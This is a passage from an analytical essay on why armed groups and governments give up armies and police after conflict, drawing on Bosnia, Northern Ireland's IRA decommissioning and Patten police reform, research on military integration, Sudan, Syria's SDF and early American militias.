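That month the acting High Representative, Louis Crishock, told the United Nations Security Council that direct challenges to the constitution had become less pronounced since early 2025. But he warned that obstruction of state institutions and attempts to build separate ones were moving the Republika Srpska towards separation in practice. The Bosnian broadcaster RTV Slon reported in *OHR upozorava* (2026) that Dodik, though banned from office, was announcing that the entity would take back powers over defence, border control and intelligence. Ownership of the old military property also remained unsettled, according to Federalna's *Izvješće visokog predstavnika UN-u* (2026). In its report to the Security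 Council that April, the entity's government accused the High Representative's office of ruling Bosnia illegally by decree and of centralising a federal country (Republic of Srpska, 2026).

Policing remains the more sensitive subject, even where the stakes look small. In March 2026 the Constitutional Court ruled against three articles of the Republika Srpska's police law. One of them had let the entity's interior ministry deal directly with foreign police. The court reserved that task for the state, acting through the coordinating directorate. *Sud BiH osporava nadležnost MUP RS* (2026), a report in the Serbian daily Novosti, quotes the entity's interior minister, who saw the ruling as a return to the principles of the failed police reform. A member of parliament from Dodik's party called it an attempt to carry out that reform piece by piece.

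## Northern Ireland: weapons first, police later

Unlike the Bosnian Serb leaders, who kept a police force that was already theirs, Irish republicans had never controlled the police in Northern Ireland and had spent decades fighting them. They gave up their weapons between 2001 and 2005 and accepted the authority of the police in 2007.

Northern Ireland is part of the United Kingdom. Most of its Protestants are unionists, who want it to stay in the UK, and most of its Catholics are nationalists, who would like it to join the Republic of Ireland. The Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was allied with the political party Sinn Féin, fought for about three decades to end British rule. The IRA called a ceasefire in 1994, broke it in February 1996 and restored it in July 1997. The Good Friday Agreement of 10 April 1998 promised a local government in which unionists and nationalists would share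 power. Of those who voted in Northern Ireland, 71 percent approved the agreement.

### What the weapons and the police meant

Unionists saw the IRA's weapons as a standing threat, while many Catholics saw them partly as insurance. New Statesman (1999) reported a widespread belief among Catholics that the IRA had to protect people whom the police would not, and described this belief as an obstacle to disarmament. The weapons were therefore a means of protection for some Catholics as well as for the movement itself, and their need for it depended on the police.

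The Agreement created a commission to reform the police force, the Royal Ulster Constabulary (RUC), which was founded in 1922. Its chairman was Chris Patten, a former British governor of Hong Kong. In *The Task of the Independent Commission on Policing* (1999), Patten and his colleagues wrote that the police were "custodians of nationhood" in one political language and "symbols of oppression" in the other. *Composition of the Police Service*, another chapter of their report, lists 11,392 officers at the end of 1998. Of these, 906, or 8 percent, were Catholic, although Catholics made up more than 40 percent of the population. Police work was also so dangerous that some officers did not dare tell their own children what they did for a living.

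Unionists identified with the RUC but did not command it. A unionist government in Belfast had controlled the police until 1972, when Britain took over security and began ruling Northern Ireland directly. In 1998 it was therefore up to the British government whether to change the police.

### From inspection to destruction

The parties had long argued over whether the IRA should disarm before or after all-party talks. In January 1996 an international body under George Mitchell, a former American senator, recommended that the IRA disarm during the talks, according to PA-X's *Mitchell Report*, an entry in a database of peace agreements. The IRA gave up no weapons until three years after the Agreement.

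In August 1997 the British and Irish governments agreed to set up the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning (IICD). "Decommissioning" was the local term for making paramilitary weapons permanently unusable or inaccessible. John de Chastelain, a retired Canadian general, chaired the commission, which began meeting an IRA representative in 1999. By 2005 his two colleagues were Tauno Nieminen, a Finnish brigadier, and Andrew Sens, an American diplomat.

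In May 2000 the IRA pledged to put its arms "completely and verifiably" beyond use. As a first step, it let two foreigners inspect three of its arms dumps that June (O'Kane 2000, *Ramaphosa's long journey into Irish history*). They were Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, and Cyril Ramaphosa, a senior member of the African National Congress. In *Report on the First Inspection of IRA Weapons Dumps* (2000), Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa announced that they had made sure nobody could use the weapons without their detecting it. They went back and reported in October 2000 and May 2001 that nobody had tampered with the dumps.

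This was inspection, the lightest degree of external control. The IRA kept custody and could have taken its guns back, though the inspectors would have found out. Outsiders learned little about the rest of the arsenal. When Lord Laird, a unionist peer, asked whether the inspections had produced a detailed list of weapons, the minister repeated the inspectors' general description and stressed their assurance about detection (Hansard 2000).

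On 6 August 2001 the commission reported that it had agreed a method of disarmament with the IRA. It announced the first act of decommissioning on 23 October, a second in April 2002 and a third in October 2003, according to *Reports and Statements by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*, a list in Ulster University's CAIN archive on the conflict. Each act covered only part of the arsenal, and the IRA insisted on keeping the details secret. After the third, de Chastelain could tell reporters only that he had seen "light", "medium" and "heavy" ordnance.

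The IRA's final act of decommissioning took place in September 2005, after its leadership authorised its representative in July to complete the process. The commissioners worked long days alongside two witnesses, Father Alec Reid, a Catholic priest, and the Reverend Harold Good, a former president of the Methodist Church in Ireland. According to the *Transcript of Press Conference given by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2005), de Chastelain and Nieminen handled every weapon, and the commissioners counted and weighed what they saw. They listed flame-throwers, surface-to-air missiles, rocket-propelled grenades and heavy machine guns.

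On 26 September the commission reported that the IRA had disposed of very large quantities of arms. De Chastelain admitted that the commission had weaker evidence that these were all the IRA's arms. The IRA said they were, and the quantities fell within the security forces' estimates, but those estimates were broad ranges. He also pointed to loose ammunition that IRA members seemed to have collected from many hiding places, and to second-hand reports that they had been searching the country for weapons. He believed the IRA but accepted that somebody might one day find a forgotten cache.

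### Disarming without surrender

The IRA would have lost the same weapons if it had handed them to the British army, but the obstacle was that a handover would have implied defeat. De Chastelain said that the word "surrender" never came up, and that some in the IRA "in no way accepted the fact that they had been defeated". These members were willing to disarm as long as they had another way to pursue their aims and nobody made them accept blame or humiliation.

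Destroying the weapons in front of a Canadian, a Finn and an American met these terms. Britain got the security it needed because the weapons were out of use, but it got no captured guns to display and no admission of defeat. The law also barred the commissioners from recording serial numbers, which presumably made it harder to use the process to gather evidence against IRA members. IRA leaders may also have worried about their own followers. De Chastelain mentioned that breakaway groups had already taken some of the arms, and a ceremony that looked like surrender could have led more members to join them.

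The IRA may also have given up less fighting power than the size of the arsenal suggests. De Chastelain guessed that replacing the weapons would take "a hell of a long time". But he added that most paramilitary activity in the previous ten years had involved home-made explosives, sometimes improvised weapons and small arms, and that anybody who wanted to make a bomb could buy fertiliser and sugar. Although the missiles were hard to replace, IRA members still knew how to make bombs. This may partly explain why the IRA could disarm without the protection of foreign troops, which Walter's work on civil wars suggests it would have demanded.

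### What the secrecy cost

Unionists wanted photographs and a list of the weapons, but the IRA refused photographs and the commission withheld its inventory. In 2005 de Chastelain explained that neither republican nor loyalist groups (the armed groups on the unionist side) wanted to seem to be disarming faster than their rivals. He promised that the two governments would get the inventories when every group had finished, and told a reporter who asked on behalf of unionist voters that "you can see for yourself".

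The commission submitted its final report in 2011 without giving even the governments an inventory of the weapons. Owen Paterson's *Written Ministerial Statement Final Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2011) quoted the commissioners' new reason, that details could encourage attacks on groups that had taken risks for peace. The records went to the United States Department of State. 4NI's *Last Decommissioning Report Published* (2011) reported that Northern Ireland's First Minister, the unionist Peter Robinson, criticized the omission.

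Because of the secrecy, unionists had little to rely on besides other people's word. Nieminen described the evidence as a series of assurances, first from the IRA, then from the commission, then from the two clergymen, and said that at some point it required trust. De Chastelain understood why people who had suffered at the hands of paramilitaries would question whether they should believe "these three foreigners". By January 2006 the commission was dealing with allegations that the IRA had kept some weapons.

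De Chastelain also thought that without confidentiality there would have been no decommissioning. Nobody can test that, but he was probably right, because the IRA had for years refused his requests for more openness. Secrecy seems to have delayed power-sharing rather than prevented it. The largest unionist party, the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), doubted the process in 2005 and still had not publicly committed to power-sharing in January 2007, but it entered government with Sinn Féin that May. Secrecy cannot explain all of the delay, because the DUP also wanted Sinn Féin to support the police.

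### Changing the police

Patten's commission published its report, with 175 recommendations, in September 1999. Its best-known proposal was that Catholics should make up half of all recruits for ten years, with every recruit qualifying on merit. Equal recruitment alone could change the force only gradually, so the commission also relied on early retirement to open up places. It forecast that the Catholic share of officers would rise from 8 percent to 17–19 percent in four years and 29–33 percent in ten. Experts had advised that a minority needs to reach somewhere between 15 and 30 percent to avoid being submerged by the majority's culture.

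The commission also proposed a new Policing Board to hold the police to account. CAIN's *The Patten Report on Policing* describes its design. Ten of the board's nineteen members would be politicians from the local assembly, with seats allocated by party strength, and the other nine would be independent. The board would appoint senior officers, negotiate the budget and adopt the yearly policing plan. It could make the Chief Constable explain operational decisions, open inquiries and, with the British minister's approval, call on him to retire. But the Chief Constable would keep operational control, so no party on the board could order or stop an arrest.

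The commission also recommended a powerful ombudsman for complaints and an oath to uphold human rights. Its proposal for a new name and badge upset many unionists, but it argued that the quarrel over symbols was about the constitution, not policing. The Ulster Unionist Party said that seats for Sinn Féin on the board would "create a channel for the involvement of terrorist organisations in policing" (Marsden, 1999, *Patten Report on reform of Royal Ulster Constabulary provokes Unionist outcry*). In one poll, 65 percent of Protestants disapproved of the report (The Irish Times, *North's new police institution must be neither a political icon*).

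London went ahead anyway, and the Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) replaced the RUC in November 2001, the month equal recruitment began. An overseer from outside Britain and Ireland tracked the reforms. CAJ (2001), a Belfast human rights group, recorded that the first was Tom Constantine, a former head of the American Drug Enforcement Administration. The Irish Times' *Fewer Catholics serving in higher ranks of PSNI* reported that by the last oversight report in 2007, the authorities had completed 140 of the 175 recommendations and more than 21 percent of officers were Catholic. The Catholic share was slightly ahead of the forecast, though the number of Catholics in top positions had fallen.

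Sinn Féin stayed off the board throughout these years. It changed its position on 28 January 2007, when about 90 percent of the delegates at a special conference in Dublin voted to support policing. Much of the reform was in place by then, but the party had also won a late concession. The St Andrews Agreement of October 2006, which set terms for reviving the power-sharing government, had allowed MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, to use PSNI officers in its work. Connolly reported in *Policing ard fheis uncertain despite Blair's MI5 concession* that on 10 January 2007 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, promised MI5 would have no role in civic policing after devolution. In its motion, Sinn Féin welcomed the promise as removing the danger of "a force within a force".

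The party also wanted control of policing and justice, which local politicians had last held in 1972, to move from London to Belfast. The Independent reported that the assembly approved the transfer on 9 March 2010 by 88 votes out of 105, with only the Ulster Unionists against. It took effect on 12 April. Sinn Féin had accepted the police three years earlier, relying on a promised transfer that its unionist rivals could have blocked.

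Accepting the police has not made Catholics equally willing to join them. Catholics made up 29.4 percent of officers ten years after the PSNI's foundation, and the share has stayed at around 30 percent since equal recruitment ended in 2011. About 45 percent of the population is from a Catholic background. Members of the British parliament warned in May 2026 that the share of Catholic officers is likely to fall, as RTÉ's *MPs call for more representative PSNI ahead of 25th anniversary* reported.

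### Are police harder to give up than armies?

The IRA gave up its last weapons sixteen months before Sinn Féin accepted the police, which appears to support the lesson from Bosnia. But the overall order is less clear, because decommissioning and equal police recruitment began within weeks of each other in autumn 2001 and then ran side by side.

The larger problem with the comparison is that republicans had no police force to give up. In the model, the loss of everyday use, *d*, was large for the Bosnian Serb leaders but may have been negative for Sinn Féin, which had no say over the police and gained seats on the body that oversaw them. The Bosnian Serb leaders turned down seats on a police board because they would have had to give up a whole police force in return. Sinn Féin did make real concessions. It gave up its refusal to recognise a police force of the British state, along with the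 IRA's claim to be the protector of Catholic districts.

Unionists lost more in the reform, since the force they thought of as theirs changed its name, its badge and half its intake. London imposed these changes on them, whereas the Republika Srpska's assembly agreed to give up its army. Unionists had also lost control of the police nearly thirty years earlier. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether a government would willingly hand over its police. It shows that a hostile movement can come to accept a police force it has never controlled, once the force has changed and the movement has a share in its oversight.

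### Was the IRA already contained?

A simpler explanation for the disarmament is that the IRA had little left to lose. In October 2000 senior security sources said that it had run down its main military operation and stopped training with mortars, landmines and heavier machine guns, according to The Irish Times' *Inspectors are expected to verify that IRA weapons remain unused*. Much of the arsenal was also about twenty years old. In the model, an actor with less to lose by disarming needs less confidence that the other side will keep its promise. Suppose an actor's chance of winning is only 0.2, disarming cuts it to 0.1, and the other side promises it a share of 0.2. With the other numbers unchanged, it needs to believe the promise has at least a 0.25 chance of being kept, compared with 0.70 for an evenly matched actor.

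Containment probably explains part of the IRA's decision to disarm. But the direction of cause is uncertain, because a movement that had already chosen politics would also stop training with mortars. Anonymous security officials are also not ideal witnesses to how well the security forces had done. Nieminen saw some "very modern weapons" from the 1990s among those the IRA gave up, so the arsenal was not all scrap. Nor does containment explain why the IRA took eight years from its second ceasefire to finish disarming, or why it cared so much about photographs and the word "surrender". Both fit better with a movement protecting its standing among its own supporters.

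Containment explains even less about the police. The IRA's weakness might have led it to stop shooting at officers, but it did not oblige Sinn Féin to sit on a board with them. Sinn Féin's vote met its obligations under the St Andrews Agreement, as Green Left's *Sinn Fein supports Northern Ireland police force* (2007) noted, and cleared the way for its return to government. This was conditionality with a reward the party's leaders could receive within months, whereas the EU had offered Bosnia's politicians membership that was years away.

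## Merging rival armies after civil wars

Many civil war settlements require former enemies to serve in one force, which researchers call military integration. The IRA faced easier terms, because it gave up its weapons but nobody expected its members to join the British army. The political scientist Roy Licklider notes in *The Missing Link(s) Between Military Integration and Civil War Resumption* (Sustainable Security, 2017) that nearly 40 percent of the peace settlements for 128 civil wars between 1945 and 2006 provided for some form of military integration.

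Integration should be easier for a rebel movement to accept than disarmament. The movement loses its separate army, but its fighters keep their weapons and salaries, and a government that wanted to break its promises would have to rely on an army full of former enemies. In the earlier model, *p′* therefore falls less far than it does under disarmament. The movement still has to worry about who commands the new army and how quickly its own is dissolved.

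### Guarantees and shared power

Walter tested her theory about guarantors on 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. She counted a settlement as successful if it left the opposition intact as a bargaining party and ended the war for at least five years. A guarantee could be as light as a foreign leader's public promise to intervene or as heavy as 10,000 troops. All six wars with a guarantee ended in a successful settlement, compared with two of the 35 without one.

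The gap is smaller than it looks, because 24 of those 35 wars never reached formal peace talks and so had no settlement to guarantee. Among the 17 wars with talks, the difference is still large, at six out of six with a guarantee and two out of eleven without. The two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit the theory. The rival parties there had no organised armies of their own to merge. They won over the generals or the tribes who did the fighting, and neither side ever had to disarm while the other could attack it.

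The perfect record for guarantees partly depends on Walter's definitions. She counted a very large foreign deployment as a guarantee if it brought peace, so a failed deployment of that size could not count against her theory. She also treats Lebanon's war as settled in 1976, although most histories date its end to 1989 or 1990. Counting Lebanon as a failure would leave five successes out of six. The harder problem is that foreign governments choose where to send troops and may prefer wars that both sides already want to end. Walter accepts that a guarantee cannot stop a war the parties would rather continue.

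Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, studied how long peace lasted after 38 civil wars from 1945 to 1998, all of which had ended in negotiation. They distinguished four kinds of power that a settlement can share or divide: political, territorial, military and economic. The more of these a settlement covered, the more likely the peace was to endure. This is evidence for broad settlements, but it does not show how much a merged army contributes by itself.

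Hoddie and Hartzell (2003) then studied military power-sharing separately in *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*. Among 16 peace agreements from 1980 to 1996 that shared or divided military power, they found that peace was significantly more likely to last where the parties fully carried out those provisions. They attribute this to implementation being a costly signal. A leader who goes through with a merger gives up some war aims and risks a revolt by his own followers, which someone planning to return to war would be less willing to do.

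### Does a merged army keep the peace?

Glassmyer and Sambanis (2008) reached a much less hopeful conclusion in *Rebel-Military Integration and Civil War Termination*, which they described as the first systematic study of agreements to bring rebels into a national army. They found that integration had no significant effect on peacebuilding in the short or long term. They partly blamed badly designed agreements that the parties never fully carried out, which could not reassure anyone. They also concluded that integration works more as an economic measure, by giving former fighters a wage, than as a security guarantee for their side.

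Licklider then organised a set of case studies, published in 2014 as *New Armies from Old*. The eleven cases, which run from Sudan's settlement of 1972 to Burundi's of 2004, are not a random sample. In an early draft of the findings, *Merging Competing Militaries after Civil Wars* (2013), Licklider explains that he listed 22 possible cases and chose among them according to which specialists were willing to write. He also excluded countries that had never attempted a merger. The project measured success by whether the new army could serve as a national symbol, fight foreign enemies at a level suited to its means, and put down unrest among the groups that supplied most of its soldiers. It separately assessed whether the merger had made another civil war less likely.

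Building a merged army was easier than Licklider had expected. Training former enemies together led to no more than minor violence in any of the eleven countries. The recruits had volunteered and knew they would have to get along, and in several countries they avoided talking about the war. Rwanda instead required fighters from both sides to discuss the past at length. South Africa had to combine eight forces, ranging from a modern army to guerrilla movements, that had no common language. It gave officers shortened versions of the usual courses and had to replace a fair number of trainers.

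The effect on peace was much harder to find. The project tested several ways a merged army might help. Joining could show that leaders were sincere, for instance, or the new force might protect them, employ men who would otherwise fight, or serve as a symbol of unity. Licklider asked each author whether any of these had happened in their country. By his 2017 account, the only effect that even a few of them reported was the army's value as an example of unity for other institutions. He had begun the project expecting mergers to be difficult but useful, and finished it believing they were easy but not useful.

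### Krebs and Licklider's case against outside pressure

Ronald Krebs, who had contributed to the project, joined Licklider in turning this finding into advice. Krebs and Licklider (2016), in *Misplaced Faith in Military Integration after Civil War*, sort the same eleven cases by how deeply each country integrated its army:

| Depth of integration | Countries | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Philippines, Rwanda, Sudan, Zimbabwe | Substantial violence resumed |
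| Mixed | Bosnia, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sierra Leone, South Africa | Roughly durable peace |
| Substantial | Burundi, Lebanon, Mozambique | Fairly durable peace |

In the table, only the countries with shallow mergers went back to serious violence, which appears to support integration. Krebs and Licklider accept the correlation but argue that the politics behind each settlement produced both the depth of the merger and the peace or violence that followed. Leaders who trust one another, or who are exhausted by war, will merge their armies and keep the peace, while leaders who expect more fighting will hold some of their forces back. In the Philippines, for example, the Moro National Liberation Front made peace because it was losing. Its decline also explains why the government took in its fighters only superficially, and why a rival movement that had not made peace kept fighting.

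Krebs and Licklider (2016) also think the policy can do harm, because a strong army in a weak state may be tempted to seize power or fight abroad. Foreign governments played a decisive part in five of the eleven mergers and a major part in three others, but they do not live with the consequences. In *United They Fall*, Krebs and Licklider therefore call it "unwise and unethical" to press integration on reluctant local forces. Licklider still thinks foreigners can help where local leaders want a merger.

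Good Authority's *Uniting warring armies after a civil war sounds like a good idea* (2016) also suggests why outsiders like merging armies. Foreign officers know how to train soldiers, whereas reforming courts and police threatens more entrenched interests. The contrast between Bosnia's army and its police fits this explanation well. The explanation implies that foreigners may merge armies because they can, not because the army is the main danger.

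The cases can be read differently, as Licklider's own draft shows. It calls Rwanda "a major success", because the victorious army absorbed roughly 50,000 former enemy soldiers and people involved in the genocide, and then fought well. It calls Congo "a total failure". Three years later, the table listed Rwanda among the shallow mergers that returned to violence and Congo among the countries at peace. The two works address somewhat different questions, since an army's effectiveness doesn't determine whether its country is at peace. But with eleven cases, reclassifying one or two changes the pattern. Congo has also turned out worse than the table suggests. The M23 rebellion there began in 2012 as a mutiny by former rebels whom the government had taken into the army three years earlier, and in January 2025 its fighters captured Goma, the largest city in the east.

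Burundi offers the best evidence that integration can change the people who take part. Samii (2013), in *Perils or Promise of Ethnic Integration?*, studied the country's army after a civil war between a Tutsi-dominated military and mostly Hutu rebels. The army used ethnic quotas and became deeply integrated and cohesive. A natural experiment, in which circumstances outside the researcher's control expose some people to a policy and not others, suggested that integration had reduced prejudice without making soldiers more conscious of ethnicity.

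Krebs and Licklider, whose article came after Samii's work, could accept all of his findings, because less prejudiced soldiers do not stop politicians from starting a war. They attribute Burundi's peace mainly to military stalemate and exhaustion. Still, Samii's result weakens the broader claim that a merged army only reflects the politics around it. If service changes soldiers' attitudes, it might later be harder for a government to turn the army against one group, and a study of why the peace held in its first decade could miss that benefit.

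Glassmyer and Sambanis answer the sceptics differently. If the poor results come from badly executed agreements, outsiders could pay for better ones and monitor them. Krebs and Licklider reply, in effect, that poor execution is usually a choice. Congo's merger was weak because regional warlords wanted a weak army that would not interfere with their business, and more money and better monitoring would not have changed that. This seems right for Congo, but it is less convincing where both sides want a merger and cannot afford one.

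### The selection problem

All these studies compare countries that chose or accepted different settlements, so those that merged rival armies may have differed from the rest before the merger.

Merging armies can look helpful or harmful even if it has no effect, depending on which countries try it. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 settlements, and that merging armies makes no difference to whether they last. Fifty are easy cases, of which 80 percent would last, and fifty are hard cases, of which 40 percent would last. If 40 easy cases and 10 hard ones try a merger, peace will last in 36 of those 50 countries, or 72 percent, compared with 48 percent of the others, and integration will look like a great success. If 10 easy cases and 40 hard ones try it instead, the percentages are reversed and integration will look harmful.

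Selection can also hide a real benefit. If the second pattern held but a merger raised the chance of lasting peace by ten percentage points everywhere, the countries that merged would have a success rate of 58 percent and the others 72 percent. A researcher who compared the two groups without adjusting for how hard each case was would advise against a policy that improved the odds in every country that tried it.

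Selection could work in both directions. Krebs and Licklider stress that leaders who already trust each other find it easier to merge their armies. But Hartzell's study of the 128 civil wars found that international mediation was the best single predictor of a merger, and Licklider suspects that mediators are called in mainly for hard cases. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* argues that earlier studies of shared government paid too little attention to a related problem, reverse causation, since governments use power sharing to manage conflict and the risk of conflict therefore also affects where they share power.

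The direction of the selection bias may depend on whether researchers count signed agreements or completed mergers. Signed agreements could include many hard cases, because outsiders promote agreements in those cases, while completed mergers are more likely to come from easy ones, because distrustful leaders stop halfway. This might explain part of the difference between Glassmyer and Sambanis, who found no benefit from integration, and Hoddie and Hartzell, who found one when the parties carried out the military terms in full. Completion would then partly reflect trust that already existed. Statistical controls help only where researchers can measure what made a case hard, and they cannot easily measure how much two commanders trusted each other when they signed.

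### Sudan in 2022 and 2023

In Sudan, the partnership between the army, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, broke down before a merger began. The RSF grew out of militias that the government had used in Darfur, and it had its own recruits, foreign contacts and income from gold. The two commanders had removed President Omar al-Bashir in April 2019, and in October 2021 they had overthrown the civilian-led government that followed him.

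On 5 December 2022 Sudan's army and the RSF signed a framework agreement with a group of civilian parties. It provided for a civilian-led transition and a single professional army that would absorb the RSF, but left the timetable and the details of military reform to later talks. In those talks, the army proposed to complete the merger in about two years, while the RSF wanted ten. Until the merger was complete, the army wanted the RSF to answer to its own commander-in-chief, Burhan, while the RSF's leader, Dagalo, wanted to answer to a civilian head of state. The parties missed two dates for signing a final agreement, 1 and 6 April 2023, and war broke out in Khartoum on 15 April.

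A six-year compromise between the army's two-year plan and the RSF's ten-year plan would not have settled much, because the timetable determined how long Dagalo would have an army to enforce the rest of the bargain. Under the army's plan, he would have lost it at about the time an elected government was due to take over, while the RSF's plan would have let him keep it long after the transition ended, whatever the next government wanted. For Burhan, ten years meant tolerating a second army that could go on recruiting and earning money.

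Who commanded the RSF mattered at least as much as the timetable, because the commander could change the timetable in practice. With authority over the RSF's postings and promotions, Burhan could have scattered its best units within months, even under a ten-year plan. A civilian head of state would have had no troops of his own to make Dagalo keep to a two-year plan. Command and the timetable were therefore hard to settle separately, and settling both would have decided which general prevailed if they fell out.

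Powell's threshold for war between patient parties helps to show why. If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, the threshold is a shift of 0.25 in the chance of winning within a single period. If a merger cuts the RSF's chance from 0.5 to 0.1 at an even pace over two years, each year's shift is 0.2, and a deal is possible. If Burhan takes command on the first day and this causes most of the loss, the shift could approach 0.4 at once, and Dagalo would rather fight. The figures are invented, but they show how a timetable that looks gradual can contain one sudden shift.

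Nobody in Sudan could guarantee the bargain. The United Nations, the African Union and the regional Intergovernmental Authority on Development supported the talks but had no force in Khartoum that could protect either side. The peacekeeping mission in Darfur had ended in December 2020. Walter's reasoning implies that each general had to consider what the other might do halfway through the merger.

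The talks were probably not the only cause of the war. The generals also competed for money and foreign backing, and supporters of Bashir's old government had reasons to wreck the transition. Each side accuses the other of attacking first. By Krebs and Licklider's argument, this rivalry was likely to cause trouble with or without a merger. Yet Burhan and Dagalo had shared power, uneasily, for almost four years. A deadline for merging their forces meant they could no longer put off deciding who would command whom.

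An earlier case is Rwanda, where the Arusha Accords of 1993 would have merged the Hutu-led government's army with the Tutsi rebels. The merger never took place, but Licklider thinks the plan for it was one important reason why opponents rejected the accords before the genocide of 1994. He concludes that the mere threat of a merger can help cause a war. This is a stronger warning than the statistical finding that mergers do little good, because studies limited to mergers that went ahead leave out cases like Sudan in 2023.

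### The Syrian Democratic Forces and Damascus

Syria's new government faced much the same questions with a weaker opponent. The Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led alliance that had fought the Islamic State with American support, held most of the north-east when President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. On 10 March 2025 the SDF's commander, Mazloum Abdi, and Syria's president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, agreed to merge the region's civil and military institutions, including border crossings and oil fields, into the state by the end of the year.

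Like Sudan's framework, the agreement did not specify how the merger would work. The SDF wanted to join as formations under its own commanders, while Damascus wanted its members to join individually. By December Damascus was reportedly willing to accept three SDF divisions if the SDF gave up part of its chain of command and let other army units into the north-east. The deadline passed without a merger.

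Fighting broke out in Kurdish districts of Aleppo on 6 January 2026 and spread east. Within two weeks the SDF had lost Raqqa and most of Deir ez-Zor, two largely Arab provinces where many local fighters changed sides. On 18 January the parties announced terms under which SDF members would enter the army and police as individuals, after vetting. Clashes continued, and the terms did not last. Under a new agreement on 30 January, one army division would contain three SDF brigades, and another brigade, from Kobani, would sit within a division in Aleppo province. In the first days of February, Interior Ministry forces entered Hasakah and Qamishli, the main cities the SDF still held.

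The form of the merger changed with the military balance, as Krebs and Licklider would expect. The SDF negotiated for divisions while it held the north-east, but settled for a few brigades after losing much of the region. It also lost the closest it had to a guarantor, the United States. On 20 January the American envoy, Tom Barrack, said that the SDF's original purpose as the main force against the Islamic State had largely expired.

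Damascus probably allowed some brigades despite winning so easily partly because the remaining districts were mostly Kurdish and would have been harder to take by force than Raqqa. A few brigades confined to those districts also threatened the government much less than an army holding a quarter of the country. Sudan's generals did not have this option in 2023, because neither could dictate terms to the other and the RSF was too large to keep as a harmless exception.

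### Whole units or individuals

Fighters who join the national army as a unit keep their comrades and usually their officers, and can leave together. A distrustful movement can accept this arrangement more easily because it is easier to reverse. For the same reason, the state gains less from it, since the rival force may survive inside the national army. Fighters who join one at a time lose the protection of their unit almost at once, unless the settlement protects their side through senior posts or a veto.

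The evidence seems to favour integrating former enemies as individuals. In nine of Licklider's eleven cases they joined that way, apparently without the violence one might fear. The exceptions were Bosnia, where outsiders still oversee the peace, and Sudan after 1972, where war resumed eleven years later. Bussmann studied 77 post-conflict societies and found that civil war was more likely to recur where rebel forces stayed separate during integration or where the military had an important role in the economy. The second finding is relevant to a force with its own gold business.

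But movements insist on separate units when they distrust the government, and distrust also makes war more likely, so separate units could be a sign of danger more than a cause of it. Sudan's earlier war also complicates the comparison. The peace of 1972 broke down when President Gaafar Nimeiri tried to integrate the army further and strengthen the central state. Southern soldiers had accepted a national army in which they kept their own units, and his attempt to change that arrangement helped restart the war. A government that admits whole units but plans to break them up later only postpones the commitment problem.

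Burundi took a middle course that may suit more countries: soldiers joined as individuals, but each ethnic group had a fixed half of the army. Licklider found that simple quotas like this often worked better than shares based on population, because nobody could dispute the figures. A quota also gives each side some protection after its own units are disbanded, provided it covers the officers who give the orders. Walter quotes Robert Mugabe, then the leader of one of Rhodesia's rebel movements, as preferring to let his opponent, Ian Smith, have every seat in parliament as long as the rebels had the army.

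## The American states and their militias

In 1787 the thirteen American states had to decide how much military power to give a new federal government. They had fought on the same side against Britain, so they did not have to merge rival armies. They gave the federal government less power than France and its neighbours later proposed to give a common European army, and they kept their militias, the part-time citizen forces they had run since colonial times. Federal control over the militias then grew for two centuries.

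### What the states gave up in 1787

Under the Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, Congress could decide on war and peace but had to ask the states for soldiers and money. Each state gained from the common defence whether or not it contributed, so most contributed as little as they could. According to *Amalgamated Security Communities* (Harvey 2011), a doctoral thesis on states that formed through voluntary mergers, the states paid Congress nothing from 1775 through 1777. In June 1784 Congress dismissed the last of the wartime army, except for 80 caretakers at two forts. The next day it agreed to form one regiment of 700 men from the militias of four states.

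In 1786 indebted farmers in western Massachusetts took up arms in Shays' Rebellion. The Secretary of War could not get the money to send federal troops. Massachusetts could not afford troops either, so its militia commander had to ask wealthy residents to pay for a force. The delegates who met in Philadelphia a few months later to write a new constitution had this failure in mind.

The Constitution allows Congress to levy taxes and raise an army, though Congress may not fund the army for more than two years at a time. Congress may call out the militia only to enforce federal law, suppress insurrections or repel invasions. It makes the rules for organising, arming and disciplining the militia, but the states appoint the officers and train the men. The president commands militiamen only while they are in federal service. The states may not keep regular troops in peacetime without the consent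 of Congress.

In terms of the earlier model, *p′* stayed close to *p* for the American states because they kept their own forces while letting a second force grow beside them. They also kept the everyday use of their militias, so *d* was close to zero, and they gained a government that could pay for a common defence.

### The fear of a standing army

The Anti-Federalists, who opposed the Constitution, worried mainly about the future. They warned that a president with a permanent army could use it to collect taxes and crush dissent, and could send one state's militia to force another state to obey. This was a commitment problem, because the army that Congress could afford in 1787 threatened nobody, but a later Congress could build a much larger one.

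Alexander Hamilton and James Madison replied in the *Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays in favour of the Constitution. In No. 29 Hamilton argued that a good militia would reduce the need for an army. If the country had to raise an army anyway, he thought, that army could not endanger a large body of citizens who were almost as well trained. He also expected the militia to stay loyal to the states because they would appoint its officers. But he admitted that training every citizen to that standard would cost too much, so he suggested a smaller, select corps.

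In Federalist No. 46, Madison estimated that the country could support a regular army of at most 25,000 to 30,000 men. Nearly half a million armed citizens under their own state governments would oppose it, outnumbering it by about seventeen to one.

Madison's safeguard had the advantage of not relying on anyone's promise, but it worked only while the army stayed small and the militia stayed ready, and the Constitution guaranteed neither. Congress must vote on army funding at least every two years, but it can keep renewing the funding indefinitely. George Mason of Virginia saw that Congress could also ruin the militia by neglecting to arm it. Under the Militia Act of 1792, each militiaman had to buy his own musket. The states were themselves responsible for much of the militia's neglect. By the 1830s, according to Harvey, most of the militia was untrained and short of weapons, and some states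 had abolished their militia laws altogether.

### How governors lost the power to refuse

| Stage | Who paid | Who commanded | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles of Confederation, 1781–1789 | The states, when Congress asked | Congress's generals over the common army; the states over their militias | Any state |
| War of 1812 | Washington for militia in its service; states for the rest | The president after a call-up, otherwise governors | Governors, in practice |
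| *Martin v. Mott*, 1827 | As before | As before | No militiaman, in law |
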